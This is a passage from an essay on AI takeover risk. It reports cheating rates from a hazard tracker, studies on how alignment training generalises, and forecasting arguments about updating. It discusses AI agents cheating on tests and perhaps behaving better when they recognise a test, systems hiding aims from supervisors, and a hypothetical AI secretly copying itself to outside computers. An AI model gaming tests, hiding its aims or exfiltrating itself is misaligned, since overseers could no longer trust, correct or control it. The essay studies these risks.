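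1.6 × 0.7 / 0.9 ≈ 1.24,

which moves her from 6% to about 7.4%. She would have reached 9.3% if she had counted only the recklessness.

### Some models cheat far more than others

Gray Swan, a security company, measured how often AI agents cheat across 25 test scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), launched in early December, shows very large differences in the rates of cheating.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
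|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models available, so cheating evidently doesn't have to increase with ability. The gap between Google's two models also suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce it. This gives some support to Grace's idea that customers who notice bad behaviour will push companies to build better-behaved systems.

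But companies were selling models that cheated in more than half of the runs. If a takeover needs only one badly behaved system, the risk may depend more on the worst developer than on the best. Even a rate of 0.8% would mean 8,000 cases of cheating in a million runs, if ordinary work led to cheating as often as the tests did. A low score could also mean that a model recognizes tests and behaves better in them.

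Cheating by AI systems is weak evidence that they will take over, just as an employee's faked expenses are weak evidence that he plans to seize the company. Crude cheating reveals little about whether AI systems will take over through a secret long-term plan, since a careful schemer would avoid it. It is better evidence of whether they will damage human control while trying to get a good score.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

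Nobody can safely give an AI system a real opportunity to take over the world and see what it does, so developers have to train it in other situations and hope that its good behaviour carries over.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found that training in good behaviour sometimes carries over to situations unlike those in the training. They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut misbehaviour to about zero on a test that put the models themselves in fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is very different from resisting temptation. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. When the researchers instead trained models directly on cases like those in the test, test scores improved but results on separate audits didn't.

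That last result is a reason to treat test scores with caution, because a model can learn to pass a test without behaving better in general. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, was less hopeful. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

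The two findings are compatible, since some kinds of training may carry over much better than others. Both bear on the second premise and on Grace's comparison between learning values and learning faces. A system that had learned human values as well as image models have learned faces should apply them in unfamiliar situations. *Teaching Claude Why* makes it more believable that AI systems will do this, but Lindsey's judgement is a reason not to assume it. A reader who was already unsure whether *d*, the distance between an AI system's values and human ones, would be small has little reason to become much more or less confident.

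### Expecting to be more worried later

Many people become more worried each time a better AI system comes out. Soon after GPT-4's release, Carlsmith argued that they often should have been more worried beforehand. If a person can predict that AI will improve and that the improvement will frighten her, she already has a reason to be frightened.

His example concerns GPT-6, which was then years away. Someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". Asked from a distance, she guesses that doom would be 20% likely in that case and 10% likely otherwise, so her total is

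0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18, or 18%.

But if she actually met such a system, her estimate would be 50%. Using that figure in place of her guess gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%. If she trusts the judgement she would make then, her estimate should be 42% now.

Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. His original 5% estimate implied that if people built the advanced systems he was describing, he would be about 92% sure that humanity would be all right. When he imagined actually seeing those systems, he expected to be much more afraid.

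The rule that limits how confidently a person can predict a large rise in her own probability is strictest when that probability starts very low. Carlsmith applies it to Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million. Anyone with that estimate should see at most a one in 10,000 chance of ever finding evidence that raises it to 0.2%, which is 10,000 times as high. The rule also applies to people almost certain of doom. Someone at 99.99% should see less than a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

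Some increases in probability are predictable and still reasonable. Carlsmith credits Grace with the example of a boat on a river that has an 80% chance of leading to a waterfall. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so they put their risk of dying at 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile ahead will tell them so. They will probably see no sign, and will then raise their estimate to 10%. Similarly, a sceptic who expects superhuman AI to arrive but thinks it will probably be harmless can expect to become somewhat more worried as it gets closer, but not to jump to 50% unless she also learns something surprising about the danger.

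The argument depends on whether the sceptic's later fear would be a response to evidence. A woman who is afraid of flying knows that she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane, but that gives her no reason to think so now. Carlsmith usually trusts his future self about AI because that person will have seen more. A sceptic can reasonably trust her future self less if she expects frightening headlines to affect her more than they should.

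METR's assessment tested this in November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his forecasts because he had already expected fast progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says anyone who made major changes must have been mistaken earlier. This is too strong if he means they had reasoned badly. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and someone can make a sensible forecast and then learn something surprising.

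Repeated surprises in the same direction are harder to excuse than a single one. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra explains that she soon found her January 2026 forecasts about AI software engineering much too conservative. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI. Someone who notices this pattern in her own forecasts should raise her next one before the evidence arrives.

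Worried people can also make predictable mistakes, such as refusing to be reassured when nothing happens. How much they should be reassured depends on what they predicted. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* compares two theories about nuclear war. One gives a 2% chance of a nuclear strike each time the West sends Ukraine a new kind of weapon, and the other gives no chance. If someone starts out thinking the theories equally likely and three new weapons lead to no strike, the probability of the first theory should fall only to 48.5%. The same calculation applies to a theory that gives AI takeover a 2% chance each year. But the probability of a theory that gave takeover a 50% chance each year would fall from 50% to 11% after three years without a takeover.

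### What would change people's minds

Carlsmith asks what a sceptic would expect to see if she were right. She might expect AI progress to stall, researchers to learn to read what goes on inside AI systems, or those systems to show no signs of deception and cheating. By December 2026 progress had not stalled, and cheating was common in some models. A sceptic who expected progress to stall or cheating not to appear should be more worried than before. One who expected fast progress and some cheating, and thought neither was dangerous, has less reason to change her mind.

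The most important evidence for her would be an AI system that pursued an aim nobody had given it and hid this from the people supervising it. Anthropic looked for both in the four incidents and found neither. A worried person should worry less if alignment training kept working in unfamiliar situations and if cheating continued to fall as systems became more capable, on tests they couldn't recognize as tests.

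The same observation could move the two people in opposite directions. Suppose a company catches an AI system secretly copying itself to outside computers and easily shuts it down. The sceptic, who starts at 0.5%, had doubted that any system would try this. She thinks the incident is 40% likely if takeover is coming and 5% likely if it isn't, so her estimate rises to 3.9%. The worried person, who starts at 30%, had expected dangerous systems to be too clever to get caught. He thinks the incident is 10% likely if takeover is coming and 30% likely if it isn't, because catching the system shows that people can supervise it. His estimate falls to 12.5%. If the system had escaped and nobody could shut it down, both would have had reason to worry more.
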